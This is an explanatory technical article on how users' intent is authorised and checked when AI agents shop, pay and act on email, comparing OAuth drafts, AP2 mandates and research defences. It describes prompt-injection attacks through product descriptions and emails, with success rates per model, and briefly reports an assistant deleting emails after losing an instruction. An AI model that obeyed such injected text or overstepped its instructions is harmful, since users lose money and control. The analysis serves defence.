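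The user approves the sentence, but the shop enforces the rule and the token's expiry time. The agent could add ten items at $49 each in separate transactions, and if the same service also handled checkout, the rule would let the agent buy them. The word "night" is missing from what the shop enforces. The user in the sample clicks at about 10:23 a.m. UTC, and the token takes effect at once. Elsewhere in the draft, Liu and colleagues say "night" could mean midnight to 6 a.m., but the sample token would cover none of those hours in UTC.

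The example probably omits some of these conditions for simplicity, since Rego can express them all. A later draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes a rule that names the cart as well as the amount. But the example still shows that a user can approve a reasonable sentence while the server stores a looser rule. The signature proves which sentence the server recorded, but not that the rule means the same thing.

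An error could enter at several points. The agent might misread the message and set the limit at $500. The authorization server might then describe the rule badly. The draft doesn't specify how the server writes its sentence, and the server has no information about a cart or a promotion if the rule contains only an amount. Under the July framework, a shop that refuses a request can return the conditions that a new request must meet, and the agent writes a new rule to fit them. The new rule then reflects the shop's requirements as well as the user's message.

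Liu and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary code is trustworthy but its language model is not. The model can't issue a token, because that requires the user's click and the server's signature. But the trusted code signs whatever rule the model generates, so the user has to read the sentence carefully to catch a bad interpretation.

Even so, the record is much better evidence than a scope that covers all changes to the cart. If the user later complains that a $45 phone case wasn't cheap, the shop can show that she approved a limit of $50. The shop's resource server also receives this evidence with the token, whereas an ordinary OAuth server usually doesn't share its consent records.

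### Leaving out the user's own words

The agent sends the shop its proposal without the user's message, so the shop never receives the phrase "something cheap". At most, the agent may include a reference to the message, such as an identifier or a hash of the text.

Sending the shop only the rule protects privacy, because people often tell an assistant more than a shop needs to know. If someone wrote "add something cheap, I've just lost my job", the shop would learn only about the $50 limit. But the shop also can't compare the rule with the request. If the user and the company that runs the agent later disagree about what she asked for, the company may have the only log of the conversation, and it has an interest in the outcome.

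No field in the draft's sample token contains the user's words, although Liu and colleagues say the audit trail records what the user originally said. They gave the same description in the February version. The trail is meant to settle cases in which a user denies having asked for anything to go in the cart, but the sample has only the server's sentence, which is the interpretation that such a user would be disputing.

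If the server stored a hash of the user's message when the user approved the request, the company couldn't later produce a different message that matched it. But the agent computes the hash, so it could have used the wrong message. If the message is short, anyone with the hash could also try likely sentences until one matched, unless the agent had mixed in random data before hashing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the server could use the reference to display the user's original intent on the consent screen. It can't recover the message from a hash, and if it uses an identifier to fetch the message, the shop's server receives the user's words after all.

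In June 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues turned the evidence field into a separate proposal, *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, based on Rich Authorization Requests. They acknowledge that the signature proves only that the authorization server recorded a confirmation. That server controls both the consent screen and the signing key, so a dishonest or compromised server could invent the record. The resource server usually can't check the text shown to the user, because it took no part in the exchange.

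For cases that need stronger proof, they recommend a signature from the user or an independent audit. Some payment mandates also rely on user signatures. Li (2026) proposes a way for a service to obtain the user's public key, which it could use to check evidence the user had signed. The service still has to trust the authorization server, which confirms that the key belongs to the user.

The June draft also has an optional field for how much interpretation took place, with four levels from "none" to "high". Turning "cheap headphones" into a $50 limit counts as medium, and turning "plan my trip to Tokyo" into searches and bookings counts as high. This could help an auditor decide where to look. But a server that never received the user's words can't check how far the agent departed from them, so it would have to rely on the agent's assessment. The server's signature on the evidence doesn't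 cover this field, although a signature on the whole token would.

Liu and colleagues define confirmation as an explicit action by the user, but the values they recommend for recording that action include `implicit_consent` alongside button clicks and PIN entry. A shop that received a signed record with this value would have no evidence that the user had done anything to confirm.

Even the sentence displayed to the user can reveal too much. Because shops may log the tokens they receive, the July framework by Liu and colleagues recommends using operation identifiers instead of descriptions that might contain personal data. An identifier shows what the user read only if someone keeps the matching text. The server could keep that text and release it in a dispute. This would protect the user's privacy better than putting the sentence in every token, but the shop would have to get its evidence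 from the server.

### AAuth, AIMS and the status of the drafts

*Agent Operation Authorization* is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months unless updated. It is an individual proposal whose header names the OAuth working group and the "Standards Track" as goals. Liu and Zhu (2025) submitted the first version in November 2025. The third version, dated 15 March 2026, was still the newest on 1 September and was due to expire on 17 September. The June draft by Liu and colleagues, also an individual proposal, expires on 25 December.

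The two unrelated protocols named AAuth also began as individual proposals, as did the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which Kasselman and colleagues describe in their draft on agent authentication. None is a standard, and they represent the user's task quite differently.

| Design | How it represents the task | Who asserts it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Operation Authorization | A rule and a displayed sentence | The agent writes the rule; the authorization server signs a record of the sentence | The user reads the sentence; the resource server applies the rule |
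| Hardt's AAuth | An optional "mission" in ordinary language | The agent, with the user's approval | A server that represents the user |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | OAuth scopes | The agent | The authorization server |
| AIMS | Existing OAuth scopes or structured details | The agent, as an OAuth client | The authorization server and the resource server |

Hardt's "mission" preserves the most of what the user wanted. The mission is the agent's written description of what it intends to accomplish. The agent submits it to a "person server", which represents the user and can ask for their approval. Later requests refer to the approved text by its hash, and the person server can consider each new request for access in light of the mission. Unlike a spending limit, a mission could include the purpose of a purchase, such as a picnic on Saturday.

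But the agent still writes the text, so it can misstate the user's wishes as easily as in a Rego rule. A mission in ordinary language also needs interpretation every time the agent asks for something new. A program can check whether $45 is below $50, but a person or another model has to decide whether a folding table is for the picnic. The service receiving the request gets only a reference to the mission, so it depends on the person server's decision. This protects the user's privacy and suits users who trust their person server more than each shop.

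Rosenberg and White's protocol is for people who reach an agent by telephone or text message and can't easily go through OAuth's web pages. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and uses them to obtain a token with limited scopes. Rosenberg and White are particularly concerned that a model might invent details that match another customer, which would give the caller access to that customer's account. The authorization server checks who is calling, but the token contains little about what the caller wants.

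According to the draft in the IETF archive, AIMS builds on existing standards and has no mission or evidence field of its own. Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation the agent collects itself, such as a click on "Yes" before a tool call, doesn't count as authorization until an authorization server has issued a grant tied to it, for example after asking the user on a separate device. If Dana's bank followed this approach, an "accept" from an MCP form wouldn't be enough to release the £180. The bank's authorization server would have to ask Dana directly, and the account number in its request would still be one the assistant had copied from an email.

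## What does a signed payment mandate prove?

If Dana's bank asked her directly before paying, as AIMS recommends, the evidence would still be the bank's own record of her answer. A payment mandate can be stronger evidence because a key on the user's own device can sign it. The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". Whether AP2 keeps that promise depends partly on who writes and signs each part of a purchase.

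### Two mandates for one order

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to buy a kettle. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent, here Dana's assistant, finds a kettle and puts the order together.
- The merchant sets the price and completes the order.
- The credential provider, such as Dana's digital wallet, releases a token that the merchant can use to charge her card.
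- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface shows Dana what she is approving and obtains her consent.

The shopping agent normally uses a language model. The trusted surface must not use one, and the other three roles may, as long as ordinary code does all the checking. One company can fill several roles or even all five, so the maker of Dana's assistant could also run the screen where she approves its purchases.

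The agent needs two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor what the agent may pay. A "closed" mandate covers one finished order, while an "open" mandate sets conditions for an order the agent hasn't put together yet.

A thief who stole a mandate for one payment might try to use it for a different order. To prevent this, the merchant signs the complete order, a piece of data called `checkout_jwt`, and both closed mandates include its hash:

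`checkout_hash = transaction_id = BASE64URL(SHA-256(checkout_jwt))`

The Checkout Mandate stores this value as `checkout_hash`, and the Payment Mandate stores it as `transaction_id`. If anyone changes the item or the price, the hash no longer matches. The payment companies can check the link without seeing what Dana bought. They could still try to guess the order by hashing likely ones, so the merchant has to use a type of signature that contains random data.

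### Who signs when the user is present or absent

If Dana is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The assistant chooses a £35 kettle, and the merchant signs the order.
2. The assistant picks one of Dana's cards and writes both closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface displays them. Dana approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both with her key.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
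5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the order and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the merchant each sign a receipt.

Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, also covers purchases made while the user is away. Google's example is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale. In the documentation's sample data, the user wants one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for no more than $200. The agent writes these conditions into open mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user and signs them with the user's key. The mandates are valid for an hour and include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

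The user then leaves. When the agent finds the trainers at $199, the merchant signs the order, and the agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive the open and closed mandates together and check that the order meets every relevant condition. They must treat any condition they don't recognise as failed. A merchant that can't confirm the conditions may ask for the user to come back and approve the order.

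| Document | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Order (`checkout_jwt`) | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Trusted surface, with the user's key |
| Closed mandates | Trusted surface, with the user's key | Agent, with its own key |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

The "user's key" may belong to the company that provides the agent. AP2 also lets that company show the mandate on its own trusted surface and sign it with a company key. The sample open mandates name their key `agent-provider-key-1`. The company must prevent the agent from accessing this key, but a merchant that receives such a mandate still has to trust the company's claim that Dana approved it. Liu and colleagues' design requires the same trust in the authorization server.

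In both kinds of purchase, the agent writes the mandates. According to the AP2 specification, it does so "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform". How the agent determines this is outside the specification's scope. The signatures therefore protect an interpretation the agent has already made.

Version 0.1 used different names, which still appear in some research. For example, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests version 0.2 but refers to Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates.

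| Older name | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate, with an open Payment Mandate for the spending conditions |
| Cart Mandate | The merchant's signed order and the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |

The open mandates in version 0.2 correspond only roughly to the Intent Mandate. Louck and colleagues say an Intent Mandate contained a goal in ordinary language, such as a request for a particular running shoe in size 10. The open mandates contain structured conditions instead, with no field for the user's sentence.

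### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a common format for evidence of what a user approved. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes three main elements. The format ties the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device. It records the limits of the authorization and any rules for delegating it. It also lets each party see only the details it needs, so a card issuer and a merchant can see different details of the same approval.

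AP2 defines how the parties to a purchase create and exchange mandates. Verifiable Intent would let them check the evidence under other payment protocols too, without relying on the private logs of the company that runs the agent. Kaushik expects these checks to happen at the checkout, in the card network and when the card issuer decides whether to pay. Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as an audit tool that helps settle disputes but can't prevent a purchase. On Kaushik's account, however, an issuer that checked the evidence in time could refuse a payment above Dana's limit. But the evidence still starts from what she approved, so it wouldn't show that the agent had misunderstood her.

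The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Both are starting points that members will review and develop, so version 0.2 of AP2 isn't a FIDO standard. A new group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents and how services recognise those agents.

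### A valid mandate for an $80 camera

In August, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) published *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes. They defined five kinds of deployment, such as a marketplace with many sellers behind it or a tool server that the buyer's and seller's agents share. They listed 48 threats and recorded who could carry out each one, where, with what access and for what purpose.

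They scored each threat with the formula

*score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2*

Here *C* is a conventional severity score from 0 to 10. *A* is the sum of the scores for ten agent features that could make the attack worse, such as autonomy and tool use, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. For misleading text that reaches an agent before anyone signs, *C* is 8.3 and *A* is 6.5, so the score is 7.2. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for "high", in at least one kind of deployment.

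The ranking depends heavily on *A*. Reusing a genuine mandate has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but its final score is only 6.3 or 6.7 in the two deployments that Aviv and colleagues work through. Eight other raters applied the same method to a sample of threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating. This shows that people can use the scale consistently, but not that it weights each part correctly.

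Some of the eight high threats have little to do with a user's wishes. In one, a payment platform mixes up customer records and gives one shop a credential belonging to another shop's customer. The threats most relevant here change what the agent puts in a mandate before anyone signs it. Aviv and colleagues expect merchants and payment companies to enforce the conditions in open mandates, but add that this "does not assume that the encoded constraints faithfully represent the user's intent".

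They show the difference with the example of a user who wants one camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies the range into an open mandate and leaves out any restriction on who can be paid. A second program should have noticed both changes, but it accepts them because an earlier update weakened its instructions. The user sees the $80 maximum, believes the explanation and approves. The seller later charges $80 for the same camera. All the signatures are valid, and the price is within the limit the user approved.

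This attack works only if several things go wrong. Aviv and colleagues ran it on a system they had built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their test shows that such a purchase is possible, but not how often one would happen.

They recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and refuse any maximum above the user's limit. To enforce that limit, the surface would have to get the $50 figure directly from the user, because the mandate it receives from the agent has a maximum of $80.

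### Misleading product descriptions

In September, Louck and colleagues tested a simpler attack. The attacker is a merchant who can write anything in a product description, while the user and the agent are honest and the payment companies do their jobs. The researchers ran Google's sample AP2 code unchanged, with 51 fictional users, and tried three kinds of misleading text.

| Text in the description | What it changes | Success rate | Model |
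|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another person's payment methods | The agent's request to the credential provider | 90% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| An instruction to alter the order | The items, price or payee in the signed cart | 56% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| A false claim about stock or about which product replaces another | The agent's choice of product | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

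These rates describe a determined attacker rather than an average dishonest seller, because Louck and colleagues reworded the instructions over three rounds. The success rate rose from 32% to 90% for the payment lookup and from 14% to 56% for the altered order. The false claims succeeded much less often on the older model, in 23.3% of scenarios.

Louck and colleagues then tried the false claims on more models. The claims' success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 versions of Google's models, and larger models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, accepted the claim in 67.1% of scenarios. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which accepted it in 41.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which accepted it in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option.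 A model can therefore learn to treat such claims with caution, but a merchant that accepts AP2 payments can't choose which model its customers' agents use.

They also pasted the claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, which rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the claim on a web page, it recommended the expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with a page that omitted the claim. The samples are small, but the contrast is clear. Agents usually get product information by fetching it.

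Google's sample agent for purchases made with the user present left its list of conditions empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations. Louck and colleagues present this as a gap in the protection AP2 relies on. That criticism is a little harsh, because a user who is present is supposed to approve the finished order, and conditions mainly matter when the user is absent. But without conditions, only the user's attention to the screen protects against a badly chosen product.

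### Why a false fact is harder to stop than an instruction

Product descriptions have no authority to instruct an agent. An agent can ignore an instruction to add something to the basket without knowing anything about the product, and developers can train models to do so. But an agent has to read descriptions for facts, and it couldn't shop if it ignored every statement about stock or newer models.

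The false claims contain no command for a filter to find. If the cheaper kettle really had been discontinued, Dana would probably want the assistant to buy its replacement. To check the claim, the assistant needs information from outside the description. Asking the merchant, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes did, won't help if the merchant repeats the lie.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios and accepted a factual claim made for the same purpose in 9 of 32. The comparison is only approximate because the scenarios differed. Across 27 models from six organisations, factual claims succeeded in 71.8% of trials.

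A false claim also leaves no evidence in the mandates for a later check to find. The order contains a real product at the price the merchant displayed, and all the hashes match. The false claim works like the attack by Rajani and colleagues in which the attacker affects only which branch a program takes. Even if Dana were present, the trusted surface would show her the expensive kettle and its correct price, but not the cheaper one the assistant rejected.

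### What Dana's spending limit would catch

AP2's designers don't expect to prevent this kind of manipulation. The security section of the documentation says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that developers must treat every agent as a potential attacker. If an agent chooses badly, the conditions in the open mandate should keep the damage "strictly bounded". This is a reasonable goal, and better than relying on every agent to resist every trick, but how much it protects Dana depends on which conditions the mandate contains.

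Suppose she asks the assistant to buy a kettle from a shop called Harlow's for no more than £60 while she is at work. Harlow's has two suitable kettles, one for £35 and one for £55. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of £60 and lists Harlow's as the only permitted payee.

| What goes wrong | £60 maximum | Payee list |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays another seller £35 | Misses it | Catches it |
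| Harlow's charges £75 for the kettle | Catches it | Misses it |
| The order includes a £15 descaling kit, for a total of £50 | Misses it | Misses it |
| The assistant buys a £40 toaster | Misses it | Misses it |
| A false claim that the £35 kettle is discontinued leads the assistant to buy the £55 one | Misses it | Misses it |
| The assistant writes the maximum as £600 and buys a £300 coffee machine | Misses it, because the mandate says £600 | Misses it |

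Louck and colleagues got similar results when they applied these two conditions to the outcomes of attacks on 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments to the wrong seller. A maximum equal to the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it accepted all 597 orders with an extra item, because the extra item didn't change the total.

Another AP2 condition lists the acceptable products and the quantity of each. It would block the toaster and the descaling kit, but it would block the £55 kettle only if that kettle wasn't on the list. In that case, someone would already have chosen between the two kettles, which was part of the assistant's job. The assistant also writes the list, so if it reads the false claim first, it could include the £55 kettle and leave out the £35 one.

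A lower maximum, such as £40, would also block the £55 kettle, but Dana would have to know that good kettles cost less than £40. She would also need every program to read the number the same way. The documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of pence or cents, but its example is 100.50. The example for the separate "budget" condition, which limits total spending over several purchases, is 1000.00. If the assistant wrote 6000 to mean £60 and the credential provider read it as pounds, the limit would be £6,000. This would be the same kind of mistake as Zhu and Wang's 2350 for 23.50, but in the limit itself.

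### What A-VIP blocks and what it refers to the user

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which treats the user's signed intent as a capability and checks each step of the purchase against it. It handles each of the three attacks separately.

A-VIP protects payment details by giving the agent a single-use token tied to Dana's login session, instead of letting it name the account to look up. This prevents a product description from directing the agent to someone else's cards. That attack happens before any mandate exists, so no condition in a mandate could stop it. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a credential provider could also prevent it with an ordinary check that the account belongs to the logged-in user. A-VIP's token also can't be used with another merchant or for a different order.

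A-VIP records each product and price that the merchant displays. It then rejects any order that contains an item the merchant never displayed, lists a different price, has an incorrect total or pays someone else. These checks compare numbers and identifiers, so clever wording can't get around them. In the tests, they blocked every type of altered order and didn't reject any legitimate ones.

The same checks accepted all 68 orders that resulted from successful false claims, because nothing in those orders was inconsistent. To catch such orders, A-VIP asks the user to confirm if the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule triggered a confirmation request for all 68. It also triggered one for 16 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user hadn't set a budget, but not for eight similar requests that included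 a budget.

Dana's case suggests that stating a budget can reduce a user's protection, although Louck and colleagues conclude that it avoids unnecessary questions without doing so. She set a limit of £60, so their rule would treat £55 as already authorised and require no confirmation from her. Elsewhere they write that a purchase within a generous budget would go to the user for confirmation, which contradicts the rule as they define it. A-VIP could prompt Dana for confirmation whenever the assistant passes over a cheaper kettle, whatever her budget. It would then have to determine which cheaper kettles meet her request, and she would have to read the question before answering it.

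## How can the runtime tell the user's words from everything else the agent reads?

Dana's assistant needs product descriptions and emails to do its work, so the runtime can't withhold them. But it could record who wrote them and prevent them from determining certain things, such as which account receives her money. When the assistant fetches the plumber's email, the runtime can identify exactly where the text came from, but that information has usually been lost by the time the model proposes a payment.

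### How the model's input loses track of sources

A language model works from a single sequence of text, called its context. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes, the agent's ordinary code starts this sequence with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and also includes descriptions of the available tools. When the model calls a tool, the code runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. Dana's sentence, the plumber's email and a note saved from an earlier session therefore reach the model as parts of one text.

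Runtimes often give each message a role, such as "user" or "tool", but the role isn't a reliable record of who wrote the words. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, had to allow for agent software that puts tool results in messages with the role "user". The values in a tool call have no source labels, so an account number there could even be the model's own mistake. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, notes that a legitimate tool can become unsafe if its inputs come from an untrusted source.

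Long sessions lose more information because context length is limited, so agents compact (shorten) older material. *LMLineage* (2026) cites an incident in which an assistant with mailbox access deleted business emails after compaction removed the instruction not to delete. Agents also save memories without recording where they came from, so a sentence from a stranger's email could reappear weeks later as one of the assistant's memories about Dana.

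### Do models give each source its proper weight?

One response is to label the sources in the context and rely on the model to respect the labels. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (July 2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues tested how well this works. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks, each with one correct next action, and added a statement to each that either supported that action or competed with it. Changing only the label, they marked the statement as coming from a trusted current record in one version and from an untrusted outside source in another.

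Across five models with downloadable weights, changing a statement's label changed the model's choice of tool or input in an average of 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and 1.7% when it supported that action. A model that ignored the labels would score zero, so the 5.4% is not a failure rate. When the label on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, most of the changes were improvements, with 4.0% of choices going from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

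The error rates are better evidence of a problem. Without any added statement, the models got 6.7% of choices wrong. A competing statement explicitly labeled "untrusted" raised this to 9.5%, even though the models' instructions specified which sources could settle the question. Without those instructions, the error rate was 14.9%. The instructions cut one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but slightly increased DeepSeek-V2-Lite's.

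Liao and colleagues also removed some of the valid evidence, as compaction might, and found that this could make a correct action go wrong. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an old preference in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorization, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons.

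The audit shows that a model can respond to a label without reliably obeying it. It doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the tasks were deliberately difficult and the models are weaker than today's best. The labels were also only words in the text, and a stranger can write "trusted" in an email too. An authorization check therefore needs a rule that code outside the model enforces.

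### One permitted source for each field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes such a rule in a design called IntentCap. In its example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue, or task report, in a named project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The PDFs should supply the spreadsheets' contents and perhaps the text of the issue, but they should not influence which project receives it.

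IntentCap distinguishes four sources: the user's intent, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and whatever the agent encounters while running, such as files and tool results. It then handles a proposed action in five steps:

1. A labeler assigns each input to a source according to where it entered the runtime.
2. Ordinary code works out the most that the user has authorised, from the files they selected, the destinations they named and the approvals they gave.
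3. A language model proposes a "lease", which is a short-lived permission for one action, and fills in its fields.
4. Ordinary code checks that each value comes from the one source allowed to supply that field, and that the lease stays within what the user authorised.
5. If the lease passes, the action goes ahead. A lease to create an issue expires after one use.

If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's project, the model may copy that name into the lease. The check then fails because the name isn't in the user's request. It would also catch an innocent mistake, such as reading a table heading as the project's name. IntentCap ties each field to the source that may fill it, whereas Hardy's compiler couldn't specify which authority it was using for each file.

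To test whether the four sources needed to be separate, Zheng and colleagues merged them into a single trusted context. The check then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging only some of the sources let through between 43% and 50%. With the sources separate, the check wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events. In nearly all of these test cases, then, the source was the only thing the check could use to tell a bad action from a good one. The 94% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed against agents without IntentCap.

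Dana's request names no account, so if the payee must come from the user's intent, IntentCap will refuse the genuine invoice as well as a fraudulent one. Zheng and colleagues mention that a user may authorise "selectors", which might include an instruction to take the payee from a particular document, but they don't describe how that would work. Without such a selector, Dana would have to pick the plumber's account herself.

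### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Some tasks need important details from outside text. AuthGraph, by the same three researchers who reviewed 21 agent products, lets outside text supply them within limits set beforehand. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar.

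A planner model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected tool calls and, for each important input, where the value may come from. The flight code, for example, must come from the flight search. The agent then does the task as usual, reading whatever it finds, while another model turns the log of its actions into a graph. A checker compares this graph with the plan, blocks calls unrelated to the task, and checks that each value appears in the results of the tool that was supposed to supply it. If text in a hotel listing causes the agent to book a false flight code, the checker won't find that code in the flight results.

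The planner writes the first plan before reading any emails, so no email can influence it. But the planner can't fully plan a task such as "reply to urgent emails" in advance. It writes the rest of that plan after seeing the emails, using only tools from a list it fixed earlier, so an email can still affect what the agent does with those tools. The checker also relies on a model for unexpected calls and for values it can't find by matching text. If the planner omits a rule for an input, the checker doesn't examine that input.

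Wang and colleagues ran agents on two existing tests of prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems, and AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended. Each table cell shows the result without AuthGraph, then with it.

| Test and agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | 54% → 58% |
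| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% | 43% → 44% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% | 55% → 47% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% | 38% → 31% |

AuthGraph stopped nearly all the attacks with modest drawbacks in most settings, though both models tested are now old. Its check on where values come from cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 18% to 1%. A stricter earlier design, CaMeL, stopped every attack but completed only 53% of the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o and none of the AgentDyn tasks.

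For Dana's invoice, the planner would probably require the account number to come from her email. The checker would then allow the genuine payment and reject an account number from a web page. It would also allow the fraudulent invoice, because that is an email in her mailbox. Wang and colleagues exclude this case, in which an attacker corrupts a source that the plan permits. The assistant might also be able to pay the electricity bill, since the checker only checks a permitted tool's inputs and doesn't limit how often the agent uses it.

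### Keeping the typed request out of the agent's reach

AuthGraph's planner needs a genuine copy of the user's request. The main purpose of Argus, designed by Kashyap and colleagues, is to obtain and protect such a copy. Argus is for agents that run commands on Linux, and it works in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls programs' access to files and the network.

Argus accepts text as the user's only if it arrived through the command line, the terminal or another input channel that an administrator has configured. A separate program keeps this text in memory that the agent can't read or change. A model lists the files and network addresses that the text names, along with what the user wants done to each. Ordinary code then removes from the list any file name or address that doesn't appear word for word in the text.

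In Argus, the user can extend the request by typing more, but no other part of the conversation, such as tool results or the agent's own messages, can grant permission. Kashyap and colleagues exclude the agent's messages because a model can repeat addresses it has read in injected text. If Argus trusted the whole conversation, an attacker could use injected text to get their own action approved.

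The kernel pauses riskier operations, such as sending data or changing files outside the working folder, until Argus has checked them. If neither the request nor the administrator's rules permit an operation, a model judges whether the task needs it. When Argus refuses an operation, it normally stops only the command responsible, and the agent can try another way.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, with agents that ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. They judged success by the attack's effects rather than by Argus's alerts.

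| Agent's model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as Argus did, since Claude Opus 4.7 without protection resisted more attacks than GPT-5.1 with Argus. Many of the remaining attacks used operations that ordinary tasks also need, such as web requests and searches. In those cases the judging model has to decide, and it can decide wrongly even with a perfect copy of the user's words.

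Argus would give Dana little protection against a false invoice. Its permissions cover files, network addresses and running programs, but not payees. The judging model might receive the account number if the assistant included it in a command, but could compare the number only with Dana's sentence. Once Argus allowed the connection to the bank, it would have no rule to distinguish a payment to the plumber from a payment to someone else.

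### A trusted value that the user didn't choose

A value can come from a reliable source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the directory is accurate, so the address would pass a check on provenance alone.

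IntentFlow turns the request into a "contract" that lists the action and the permitted recipient, file, database address or meeting participants. A hand-compiled directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into exact addresses. Before a tool runs, IntentFlow checks where each value came from. If a value determines whom or what the action reaches, IntentFlow also compares it with the contract. If it can't resolve a phrase, it blocks the action or asks the user, depending on the configuration. Values the user wrote in the request generally pass even if they aren't in the contract.

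In 50 test cases where a wrong value came from trusted material, IntentFlow blocked every wrong action and allowed all 50 of the matching harmless ones. A check on provenance alone blocked none of the wrong actions. A simpler rule, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50 wrong actions, but it rejected 16 of the harmless ones because the user had written a name or description instead of an address.

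In the main test of 200 attacks, IntentFlow let through 24, compared with 101 for provenance alone. All 24 altered content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. IntentFlow lets an agent take content from documents because the agent could hardly write a summary otherwise.

The benchmark behind these results favored the design by supplying the correct contracts and, in the main test, identifying the documents that contained attacks. Replacing those contracts with ones a model had extracted from the requests changed none of 400 decisions, but Ameur and colleagues caution that the test wasn't hard enough to show that extraction is accurate. Relying on the directory can also cause IntentFlow to block harmless requests. In a separate test with database addresses, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests, because it couldn't match the rest to an address. When it could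 ask a simulated user who always answered correctly, it allowed 28.

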